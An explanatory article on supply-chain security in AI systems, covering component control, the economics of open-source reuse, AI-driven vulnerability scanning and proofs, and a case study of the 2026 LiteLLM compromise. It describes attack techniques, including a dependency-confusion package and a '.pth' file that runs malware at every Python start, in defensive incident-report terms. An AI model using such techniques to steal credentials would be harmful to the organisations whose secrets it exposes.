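# Commercial off-the-shelf and open-source components in AI systems: supply-chain security and the loss of developer control

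## What an AI system is made of and who controls each part

A developer builds an AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, around one or more trained models, and usually writes only a small part of it. The rest consists of components, which are parts the developer did not make, such as software libraries, models, online services, chips and the software that runs the chips. Some components are commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products, which a supplier sells ready-made to many customers, who use them largely unchanged. Others are open source, which means that anyone may read, use, change and share the source code under the terms of its licence. The components and the people and firms who supply them make up the system's supply chain.

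Those suppliers keep some power over the finished system. Supply-chain security means finding out how much, and limiting the harm when a supplier makes a mistake, has a password stolen or drops a product. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the London innovation company Plexal and the University of Oxford cyber security centre GCSCC, found that 78% of survey participants said they had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations took part, so the finding is suggestive at best.

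### One question's path through a company chatbot

Suppose an employee types "How much parental leave do I get?" into the company's internal chatbot. The question first reaches the application code, which the company's own developers wrote. This code tracks the conversation and inserts the question into a prompt template, which is reusable text that contains instructions for the model.

Even this part relies heavily on libraries, which are packages of code that someone else wrote for reuse. LangChain and LlamaIndex, for instance, are open-source libraries for linking model calls with document searches. A dependency is a component that a piece of software needs in order to run. Libraries have their own dependencies, which the application takes on as transitive dependencies. The developer types one command, and a program called a package manager fetches the whole set from a registry, a public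 service for downloading packages or models. PyPI is the main registry for Python packages, npm for JavaScript packages, and Hugging Face for models.

In many systems, the application sends its requests to a gateway, which forwards each one to a suitable model and holds the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) needed to access the models. Whoever configures the gateway can move every user to a different model without changing the application. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe several such control points, where changing the settings alters a system's behaviour while the model file stays the same.

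The model does not contain the company's leave policy, so the application has to find the right text first. An embedding model turns the question into a vector, a long list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with a similar meaning. The retrieval index holds vectors for passages from the company's documents, and a search returns the nearest ones. An index works only with the embedding model that produced its vectors. If someone replaces that model without rebuilding the index, the search returns less relevant passages and no error appears. Package managers do not track this dependency.

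The question and the passages now go to the main model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. The company may use an open-weight model, whose weights others can download and run, often without access to the training data or code. Or it may use a model over an API (application programming interface), sending text to the provider's servers and receiving text back. In that case the provider controls every later step, and the company sees none of them. The company in this example runs an open-weight model on rented machines.

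Serving software, such as the widely used open-source vLLM, loads the weights into memory and translates the model's arithmetic into instructions for a particular chip. Developers often quantize the weights first, storing each number less precisely to save memory. A quantized model may keep the original's name but behave a little differently. The serving software's choice of chip routines can also change the numerical results, and therefore the model's answer, even when the weights are unchanged.

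The serving software runs inside a container, a bundle that holds a program and the libraries it needs. Developers usually start from a ready-made image, such as one from the chip company NVIDIA, and add layers from other sources. The result contains the dependencies of every layer, and often no single file lists them all. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components, should fill this gap.

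The driver sits below the container. It is the software the operating system uses to control the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does the model's arithmetic. The GPU also has firmware, which is software stored on the device that controls how it works. A driver update that changes one routine for rounding decimal numbers can alter the output of every model on the machine. On a rented machine, the cloud provider owns the hardware, maintains the firmware and often chooses the driver.

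The answer then travels back up, usually through guardrail software that can block it, rewrite it or make the model try again, so the employee may read something quite different from what the model itself produced.

Another part, the build pipeline, ran before the employee typed anything. It consists of the automated steps that test, assemble, sign and publish software. Pipelines hold credentials for registries and live servers, so an intruder who gets into one can publish altered code under a valid signature.

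### Five powers of control

Developer control here means the power to inspect a component, change it, decide when to update it, keep using it, and confirm which version is running. A developer can have only some of these powers over a component.

The third and fifth depend largely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component, ideally by its hash, so that the component changes only when the developer decides. If a registry later serves a different file under the same version number, the hashes do not match and the installation stops.

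When ordinary software has a reproducible build, an outsider can also compile the published source code and use a hash to check that the result matches the supplier's file bit for bit. A mismatch suggests tampering. This check doesn't work for models, because two runs of the same training procedure give different weights. The order in which GPUs schedule their work and round their sums varies from run to run, and the differences compound over millions of training steps. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, a model's hash identifies the file but provides no information about how the model was trained. Models are also harder to inspect than source code, because a programmer can learn very little from reading billions of weights.

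The table gives the usual position for six kinds of component. Contracts and products vary, especially in the lower rows.

| Component | Inspect it | Change it | Decide when to update it | Keep using it | Confirm which version is running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source library | Yes, all the source code | Yes, if the developer will maintain the changed copy | Yes, by pinning | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, by hash |
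| Open-weight model | In part: the weights, but often not the training data or code | Yes, by further training | Yes | Yes, from a saved copy, within the licence | Yes for the file, but not for how it came about |
| Model over an API | No, only its inputs and outputs | Only through prompts, settings and any fine-tuning on offer | In part, where the provider offers fixed versions | Until the provider retires it or ends access | No, the customer relies on the provider's word |
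| Vendor software | Rarely | Only through settings and extensions | Often for installed software, rarely for an online service | While the licence and the vendor last | Usually for installed software, not for an online service |
| Rented GPU | Very little beneath the customer's own software | Only the customer's own software | Not the firmware, and often not the driver | While the provider offers it | In part: the machine reports its chip and driver |
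| Chip the developer owns | Hardly: the maker keeps the design secret | Not the circuits; firmware only through the maker's updates | Mostly | Until it fails, though support may end sooner | In part, through what the device reports |

Cesarano and Monperrus put the customer's position more starkly than the API row does. They write that when a provider replaces a model, the customer cannot go back, since no version selector exists. That is too strong for some providers. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy keeps a deprecated Claude model open to existing users until a retirement date, after which requests fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, but advises customers who use a cloud platform to check which dates apply there. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* sets only 14 days' notice for models that the company removes from its cloud. So a customer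 can often stay on a chosen version for a while, but it still has no copy to fall back on and no file to hash.

Buyers of ordinary commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software have been in much the same position for decades. Boehm (1998), in *COCOTS (COnstructive COTS) Software Integration Cost Model*, warned buyers that they have "no control over a COTS product's functionality or performance" or over how it evolves. Boehm and Abts (1999), in *COTS integration: Plug and pray?*, called such products an economic necessity for most applications, but reported that most organisations had found the gains came with frustrations.

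*Commercial-Off-The-Shelf (COTS)* (Morisio and Sunderhaft, 2000), a survey for the US Air Force, describes the risks to the buyer in more detail. The buyer cannot see the source code, and the vendor decides whether and when to fix a fault. A new release may no longer work with the buyer's other products. If the vendor goes out of business, the buyer can lose all the functions it supplied. The survey draws partly on a study of 15 NASA projects, whose leaders complained of late releases and of promised functions that never arrived. The leaders' most common precautions were a close relationship with the vendor and a backup plan, such as a second-choice product. Morisio and Sunderhaft also observed that the buyer loses control over development for the same reason the buyer benefits, which is that someone else does the work.

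Most of that list would fit a contract for an AI model today. The main difference is the timing of updates. A buyer in 1998 could usually delay installing a new release, at least for a time, whereas the provider of an online model can change it on its own servers without changing any of the customer's files.

### How much code a developer takes on trust

Open-source libraries do best in the table, with a yes in every column, but the volume of code makes the first yes much weaker than it looks. Cesarano and Monperrus measured that volume for a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. They began with the roles that software has to fill in an AI system, such as training orchestrator, vector store or model registry, and had a large language model propose candidates for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog or a paper about a working system,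 documented its use in production. Then they checked that every role had at least one project and pinned each project to a released version.

The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages behind them another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. The projects a developer chooses therefore bring in nearly four times as much code from packages the developer did not choose. Of the 82.6 million lines in the projects themselves, 51 million belong to the shared layer of containers, build tools and monitoring software, where one compromised component can affect data collection, training and serving at once.

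The count covers only what package managers can trace, so it misses links that appear only at run time, such as a program's reliance on a GPU driver or a container's calls to the Linux kernel. For projects in C and C++, the languages of much low-level software, the researchers recorded only direct dependencies. They also excluded comments, blank lines, generated code and copied-in code. The survey covers open-source code, so it leaves out firmware, closed vendor software and the models themselves.

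In another respect the figure is too high for the company in the example. The 48 projects include tools for gathering data and training models, which a firm that only runs a chatbot would not install, and much of the code in any library never runs in a given product. A different choice of 48 projects would also give a different total. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact number, since no development team could read even a tenth of this code. Developers rely on other people having checked most of their open-source components. Morisio and Sunderhaft had noticed that even the source code of software that companies write for themselves can be so complex that it is practically untouchable.

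### Malicious changes, accidental flaws and suppliers' decisions

A malicious change is one made deliberately to harm a component's users. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through a component or supplier they trust. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing*, describe a late-2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own index. Without having to alter PyTorch itself, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public index PyPI. When the package manager searched both indexes, it gave priority to the PyPI copy, which collected usernames, environment variables (settings that often include credentials) and files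 from the user's home directory.

An accidental flaw is not planted by an attacker, though one may later exploit it. Smith and Ingram describe such a flaw in LangChain, where a feature for mathematical questions used a Python command that executes text as code. This let outsiders run their own code on the machine. Other flaws only make answers worse, and these can be harder to trace. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a chatbot whose quality drops after its owners rebuild the retrieval index, tighten a guardrail and edit the prompt, all within two weeks. Response times and error rates stay normal. Unless the system records which version of each part produced each answer, the owners may learn of the problem only from complaints.

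A supplier can decide to retire a model, change the terms, raise the price or shut a customer out. In these cases, the component may work exactly as the supplier intends, with no tampering to detect or bug to report.

A defence against one of these problems can be useless against another, or make it worse. Pinning a version keeps out a malicious new release, but it also keeps a known flaw in place until the developer moves to the repaired version. A saved copy protects users of an open-source library if its maintainer withdraws it, but customers of an API cannot save one. Real cases can also fall into more than one category. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. The supplier chose to update the model, but the fall in accuracy was presumably an accident, and customers could neither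 inspect nor repair it.

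## Why developers reuse components instead of writing them

Developers accept this loss of control mainly because writing the components themselves would take so much work. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the US Congress that most AI developers are like bakers, few of whom grow their own grain or keep their own hens. Lohn gave the example of Google Translate, whose developers combined ready-made components in 2016 to improve the service while cutting its code from 500,000 lines to 500. Other people wrote and maintained the software that those 500 lines relied on, so Google's translation team did not have to.

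### The cost of doing without open source

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), estimated what firms would pay if open-source software did not exist. To find out which packages firms use, they combined Census II, a study of the open-source code inside companies' software, with scans of nearly nine million websites by the firm BuiltWith (irvingwb, *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software*, 2024). They then used each package's number of lines, global wages and a standard cost model called COCOMO II to estimate the labour needed to rewrite it (mvark, *Code for Free, Worth Trillions*, 2025). The model's main author was Boehm, who also warned buyers about off-the-shelf products.

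The estimated cost of replacing open-source software depends on how many times someone would have to rewrite it. Writing every package once would cost $4.15 billion. If each firm had to write every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the researchers concluded that firms would need to spend 3.5 times more on software than they do now. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* notes that the total ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion under other assumptions.

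*Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024) objects that the $8.8 trillion figure assumes every company would rebuild everything it uses. The objection is serious because, if open source vanished, a few vendors would presumably write the missing software and sell it to everyone else. The paper also explains the arithmetic behind the 3.5 multiple. Firms now spend about $3.4 trillion on software, and adding $8.8 trillion brings the total to about 3.6 times current spending.

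The $8.8 trillion figure is a poor estimate of what the world would lose. But the comparison behind it is right for a single firm choosing between taking a free package and writing its own, because that firm would pay the whole cost of rewriting.

### Training a model or using someone else's

The case for reuse is even stronger for models because they can be so expensive to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. They put the cost of the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of the GPT-4 run in 2023. The estimates are uncertain, but they imply that the cost has about doubled each year. In 2024, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the rate of the time.

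The final training run is also only a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. OpenAI therefore spent more on research computing in one year than Hoffmann and colleagues estimate it would cost to rewrite all widely used open-source software once. Epoch AI found that final runs also took less than half of the research computing budget at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

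Using someone else's model costs very little by comparison. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Closed models, whose makers don't release the weights, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). Open models cost $0.23, 87% less, and reached about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

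Suppose 5,000 employees each ask the company chatbot ten questions per working day, and each question comes to 3,000 tokens, including the passages from the index. At those averages, a year of input would cost about $70,000 with a closed model and under $9,000 with an open one. Output costs more per token, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of a training run.

Competition explains much of the price gap. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models were also catching up faster, as the average time for one to match the best closed model's GPQA score fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

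Even so, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens. For each closed model, Nagle and Yue looked for an open one that scored higher and cost less, then calculated the saving if every user had switched. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving came to $24.8 billion for 2025. The figure is rough because OpenRouter carries around 1% of the market or less and benchmarks miss qualities that buyers care about. The open models' share has also grown a lot since then. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models now account for 69.1% of OpenRouter tokens that can be classed as open or closed.

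Someone still has to pay to develop a model that is free to use. *What comes next with open models*, from Interconnects, an AI researcher's newsletter, argues that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, when doing it well costs billions of dollars. Saving a copy of a model does not entitle a developer to the next version.

### When adopting a component pays

For smaller components, building is a realistic option, and the choice depends partly on risk. Suppose that building the gateway from the chatbot example in-house costs $300,000 and running it costs $100,000 a year, and that adopting an open-source gateway costs $50,000 a year. Over three years, the in-house gateway costs $600,000, or $200,000 a year, so adoption saves $150,000 a year.

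Now suppose the adopted gateway adds 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a compromise, such as the two malicious releases of the LiteLLM gateway in 2026. The company breaks even when the expected extra loss equals the saving:

break-even loss = yearly saving ÷ added yearly chance = $150,000 ÷ 0.05 = $3 million

Adoption is cheaper on average if a compromise would cost less than $3 million. That threshold depends heavily on the 5% added chance of compromise, which nobody can measure well. At 1%, the break-even loss is $15 million, and at 10% it is $1.5 million.

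The saving is also easy to overstate, because buyers tend to compare the price of a component with the full cost of writing one, and leave out the cost of connecting it to their other systems, installing its updates, testing the whole system after each update, and eventually replacing it. Suppose integration takes $60,000 of staff time at the start, updates and testing take $30,000 a year, and replacement takes $30,000 at the end. These costs average $60,000 a year over the three years. They reduce the saving to $90,000 a year and the break-even loss from $3 million to $1.8 million.

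The cost of switching away from a component is probably the easiest of these costs to forget, since it comes last. Nagle and Yue list it among the possible reasons customers stay with more expensive closed models, because developers tune their prompts to one model's behavior and build on features that only its provider offers. A service like OpenRouter makes it easy to send requests to a different model, but the developer still has to rewrite and retest the prompts.

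### Losses that fall on others

The company in the example may not bear the whole loss. A gateway handles employees' questions and customers' data, and an intruder can use stolen credentials to attack other firms. If half the loss falls on others, the company counts only its own half, and its break-even point doubles to $6 million.

Adopting a component can impose costs on outsiders, which economists call externalities. Suppose a compromise would cost $4 million in total, for an expected loss of $200,000 a year. That is more than the $150,000 that adoption saves, so society would be better off if the company built its own gateway. But the company bears only $100,000 of the expected loss, so it adopts the component and comes out $50,000 ahead each year. Liability rules or contracts could change the decision by making the company pay for more of the damage.

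Damage from a compromised shared component can spread far beyond one company's customers. In the Shai-Hulud attack of 2025, attackers compromised a handful of widely used packages and reached up to 25,000 projects through routine updates, according to Melina Beykou's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Beykou also argues that combining parts from many suppliers blurs responsibility, and that the incentives to verify them remain weak.

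Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, gain little from security work even when it benefits many users. If an audit of a package costs $20,000 and spares each of 10,000 user firms an expected loss of $50, it is worth $500,000. Yet no single firm gains enough to pay for it, each can wait for another to pay, and the maintainer, who would have to do the work, gains almost nothing. The Decoder's *Study*, a news report on the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, says that about 3,000 developers, 5% of the total, created 96% of the value the researchers measured. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that many projects large firms rely on have unpaid maintainers. Volunteers can choose their tasks, and Lohn observed that few choose clean-up work or security audits. Some maintainers do this work anyway, out of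 pride or because an employer pays them, but nothing ensures that they do more of it when more people depend on the project.

### Flaws found faster than maintainers fix them

AI has recently strained this arrangement. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 4,866 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that had been reported to maintainers and only 217 more marked as fixed.

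The dashboard that accompanies the ledger (Anthropic, 2026) gives a better ratio. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the difference. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, whereas VulnCheck counted only the entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's figure is therefore the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data.

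Maintainers had not yet fixed most of the reported flaws, partly because many of the reports were new. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between early September and early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some of the reports are also wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check and warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. The project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, but had not yet assessed the other nine.

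Other projects have had better experiences. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, says Anthropic's reports are as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner and rejected only one as invalid, though another 11 were duplicates. Projects can now sign up for free scans, and the reports are sent without human review. This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic by moving the checking to maintainers, but only to those who asked for the scans.

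Commercial vendors seem to have coped better than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a new release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Paid staff may explain the difference, but Anthropic chose which vendors to mention, and nobody has compared similar flaws in paid and unpaid projects.

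### Flaws in home-made code

Writing its own code would not necessarily make a company safer. The Indian Express reports that the internet company Cloudflare used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them serious. If a company with Cloudflare's expertise had that many, a small team's home-made gateway is likely to have some too, and far fewer people will look for them.

Popular open-source components get outside help that private code does not. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service has tested them since 2016, and Anthropic's scanner gives priority to established projects that matter for infrastructure. When one user reports a flaw, the fix can protect every user. There is still debate over whether open or closed software is safer in general, but code that only one company uses has no other customers or outside volunteers to test it.

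Popularity also attracts attackers. A backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool, could have given intruders control of millions of systems, according to Engadget. Code that a company writes itself cannot bring in a stranger's malicious update, except through the libraries it depends on.

The 5% in the gateway example is therefore the adopted gateway's risk minus the home-made one's, and this difference can be negative. If the home-made gateway has an 8% yearly chance of a compromise and the adopted one has 6%, adoption is both cheaper and safer. This is probably the usual case for encryption, where mistakes are easy to make and experts have studied the main libraries for years. For a small package with one maintainer and a few dozen lines of code, writing a replacement may well be safer.

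### Whether AI changes the choice

AI coding tools make writing a replacement cheaper. If they cut the cost of building the gateway from $300,000 to $60,000, and of running it from $100,000 to $60,000 a year, the in-house version costs $80,000 a year over three years. Adoption then saves only $30,000 a year before integration and the other overlooked costs, and the break-even loss falls from $3 million to $600,000. If those overlooked costs are still $60,000 a year, adoption costs more even with no added risk.

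That comparison somewhat overstates the case for building, because the same tools can also integrate, update and test a bought component. New code also starts without years of use and bug reports, whether a person or a tool wrote it. So the case for building has improved most for small components and has hardly changed for frontier models or chips. A developer can replace a small package and all its transitive dependencies with a short program that a colleague can read.

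Proofs could make up for some of the missing scrutiny. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, and it used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The length of the proofs, given in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), averages almost 1.5 million lines per library.

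Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Even millions of inputs leave most possibilities untried. Claude turned each test into a precise statement about all permitted inputs, then wrote a proof that the compiled program would not crash on any of them. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a proof for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why ordinary tests had missed it.

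Nobody has to read 180 million lines to trust the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that a language model's errors do little harm in this kind of work, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would therefore choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code without one. The argument is sound for what the proof covers, but someone still has to check that the proof proves the right thing.

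Anthropic's proofs are narrower than the number of libraries suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover only inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library. They are also limited to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. Most AI systems run on other processors and use multiple threads.

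The proofs also deal with accidental flaws rather than malicious changes. A program can copy a user's passwords, send them to an attacker and exit without crashing, so the fake torchtriton package could in principle have passed such a test. To exclude it, someone would have to state and prove a different property, for example that the program never opens a network connection.

For now, proofs probably make reuse more attractive, because one proof about a popular library can serve all its users, and each user can run the proof checker without trusting the maintainer. If proofs become cheap enough for code that only one company uses, they will make up for much of the scrutiny that in-house components lack. The company would still have to decide what to prove and pay for a new proof whenever the code changes.

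## LiteLLM: two malicious releases of an AI gateway in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, the part of a company chatbot that forwards each question to a suitable model. In 2026, attackers twice published versions of it that stole credentials from the machines of people who installed them. In March they uploaded the files with a stolen publishing token. In October they took over the project's release pipeline and used it to build and sign the malicious version.

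### Why a gateway holds so many credentials

Every model provider has its own API, with its own format for requests and replies. LiteLLM translates between these formats, so a developer can write an application once and switch models. LiteLLM's documentation lists more than 100 models that work this way. The software comes as a Python library, which runs inside an application, and as a server that a company can share. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) names NVIDIA, Netflix, AT&T and Okta among its users.

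The server needs a credential for each provider. Suppose a company has 40 applications that all use the same five providers. Without a gateway, it may have to store 200 keys in 40 places. With one, it stores five keys on the gateway and gives each application a key that works only there. The company can cut off one application without changing its accounts with the providers, but an intruder who gets into the gateway gains the access of all 40 applications.

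Accidental flaws can also expose the credentials that LiteLLM handles. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that some of its logs could contain users' API keys in plain text, and it later fixed a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks keys.

The library puts other credentials at risk too, because it runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. On a build server, a malicious version can read the keys to cloud accounts, databases and package registries. The attackers can then use the registry keys to publish more malicious packages, which collect more keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields new credentials. LiteLLM's March release was part of that cycle.

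### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The cycle reached LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software flaws. On 19 March a group calling itself TeamPCP used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also altered 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub Actions, a service that runs build pipelines. A tag is a label that its owner can move to different code, so even projects set to use an old version by its tag could receive the attackers' code.

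The security firm CloudSEK traces the break-in to an access token that had leaked earlier. Cyber Daily reports that the token's owners had issued a new one without fully revoking the old one. According to Datadog Security Labs, the attackers then attacked npm packages, Aqua's internal code and the security company Checkmarx, in that order, before reaching LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy to check the project's own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three weaknesses that let the attackers get from the scanner to the publishing credentials. The project had not pinned Trivy's version, so the pipeline fetched the malicious one automatically. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read data meant for other steps. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries, which distribute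 containers. The scanner did not need these credentials. Fixing any one of the three weaknesses would probably have prevented this theft.

Accounts differ on how the malicious versions reached PyPI. CloudSEK says LiteLLM's own build produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) instead points to evidence that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their files directly to PyPI. PyPI attributes the releases to an exposed token, which fits LiteLLM's account better. The difference matters because a rule that only the pipeline may publish would stop a direct upload but not a malicious build.

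### Malware that ran without LiteLLM

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. In 1.82.7 they hid their code in one of the gateway server's files, and it ran when a program imported, or loaded, that file. The code would not have run for someone who installed the package but never used that part of it.

Version 1.82.8 removed that condition by adding a file whose name ends in ".pth". Python reads such files from its package folder every time it starts, mainly to find other folders that contain packages, but it also executes any line that begins with "import". As ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains, the malware therefore ran whenever anyone started Python in that environment, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM. Many of those affected may never have chosen LiteLLM, since libraries for building AI agents can install it as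 a transitive dependency.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined the package, which stops further downloads.

The attackers' files never got into LiteLLM's official Docker image, so companies that ran it were safe. LiteLLM builds the image with pinned dependencies and does not use the copy of LiteLLM on PyPI. A company that built its own image that morning and let the package manager pick the newest LiteLLM was not protected in this way.

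### How long, and how many

LiteLLM says the exposure in March lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) cites Google's investigation of ADK, the company's software for building AI agents, which found a window of more than six hours.

The download figures favour PyPI's timing of 152 minutes over the 40-minute window. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, and even the higher figure comes to only about 79,000 in 40 minutes, including those pinned to older versions. At PyPI's average of 1,700 a minute, there would be about 258,000 installations in 152 minutes, and the malicious versions would account for 46% of them. It is plausible that nearly half of installations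 take the newest version, and PyPI draws the same conclusion. InfoQ's lower count of just over 40,000 downloads would fit the 40-minute window, so the sources probably differ on when the downloads stopped.

Google's figure of six hours instead covers the period in which an installation might have been affected. LiteLLM likewise advises users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the files. A company's own package store could presumably have kept supplying a saved copy after the quarantine, so a cautious investigator would use the longer window.

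The number of organisations that lost credentials is less certain. In August, Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) described an archive of the stolen data containing 433,909 files and totalling 153 gigabytes. The firm matched 118,829 of the captured build environments to 2,488 company domains, including those of Amazon, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, working from its own sources, reported more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines.

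CloudSEK's second figure is almost certainly too high as a count of pipelines. It matches the number of files in the archive and is more than three times the number of downloads. The malware could run each time Python started, so one pipeline could have produced several files. Hudson Rock found 17 environments from Samsung alone.

The number of organisations could be too high or too low. Many of the captured environments contain working passwords but no email address, domain or server name, so nobody can tell whose they are or warn the owner. In other cases the obvious clue is misleading. One record contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the data came from its subsidiary AdsWizz. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) cautions that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of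 victims. An organisation's presence in the archive shows that the attackers copied its data, but not whether anyone used it.

Confirmed damage is much rarer in the public record. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the attack had affected it. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* links six prominent breaches to the LiteLLM and Trivy campaign, but describes the routes it reconstructed as likely.

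### Two arrests

Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August and accused them of belonging to TeamPCP. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the men face a total of 14 charges, including unauthorised modification of data. Police allege that both were "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency.

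The police estimate that the whole campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations, with over 500,000 credentials stolen and clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their count of organisations is less than half of Hudson Rock's, even though it covers more attacks, so they presumably apply a stricter test for counting an organisation as affected.

They also call TeamPCP a highly organised syndicate. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido disagrees in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), describing the group as not especially sophisticated but quick to use techniques that others have published. Eriksen also sees no sign that the group carried out the original Shai-Hulud attack of 2025, whose self-spreading program it later copied. If Eriksen is right, the main techniques and code behind the March attack were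 available to anyone.

### What LiteLLM repaired

LiteLLM stopped publishing until 30 March. It replaced the stolen credentials and the maintainers' accounts, and brought in Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate. Its staff also compared the published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code on GitHub and found them clean.

LiteLLM addressed each of the three weaknesses in its pipeline. It pinned the add-ons that the pipeline uses on GitHub and started pinning the rest. It moved unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments, which Dholakia and Jaffer's *April Townhall Updates* describes as already in use. It also replaced the long-lived PyPI token with Trusted Publishing, which lets a pipeline obtain a short-lived token for each release.

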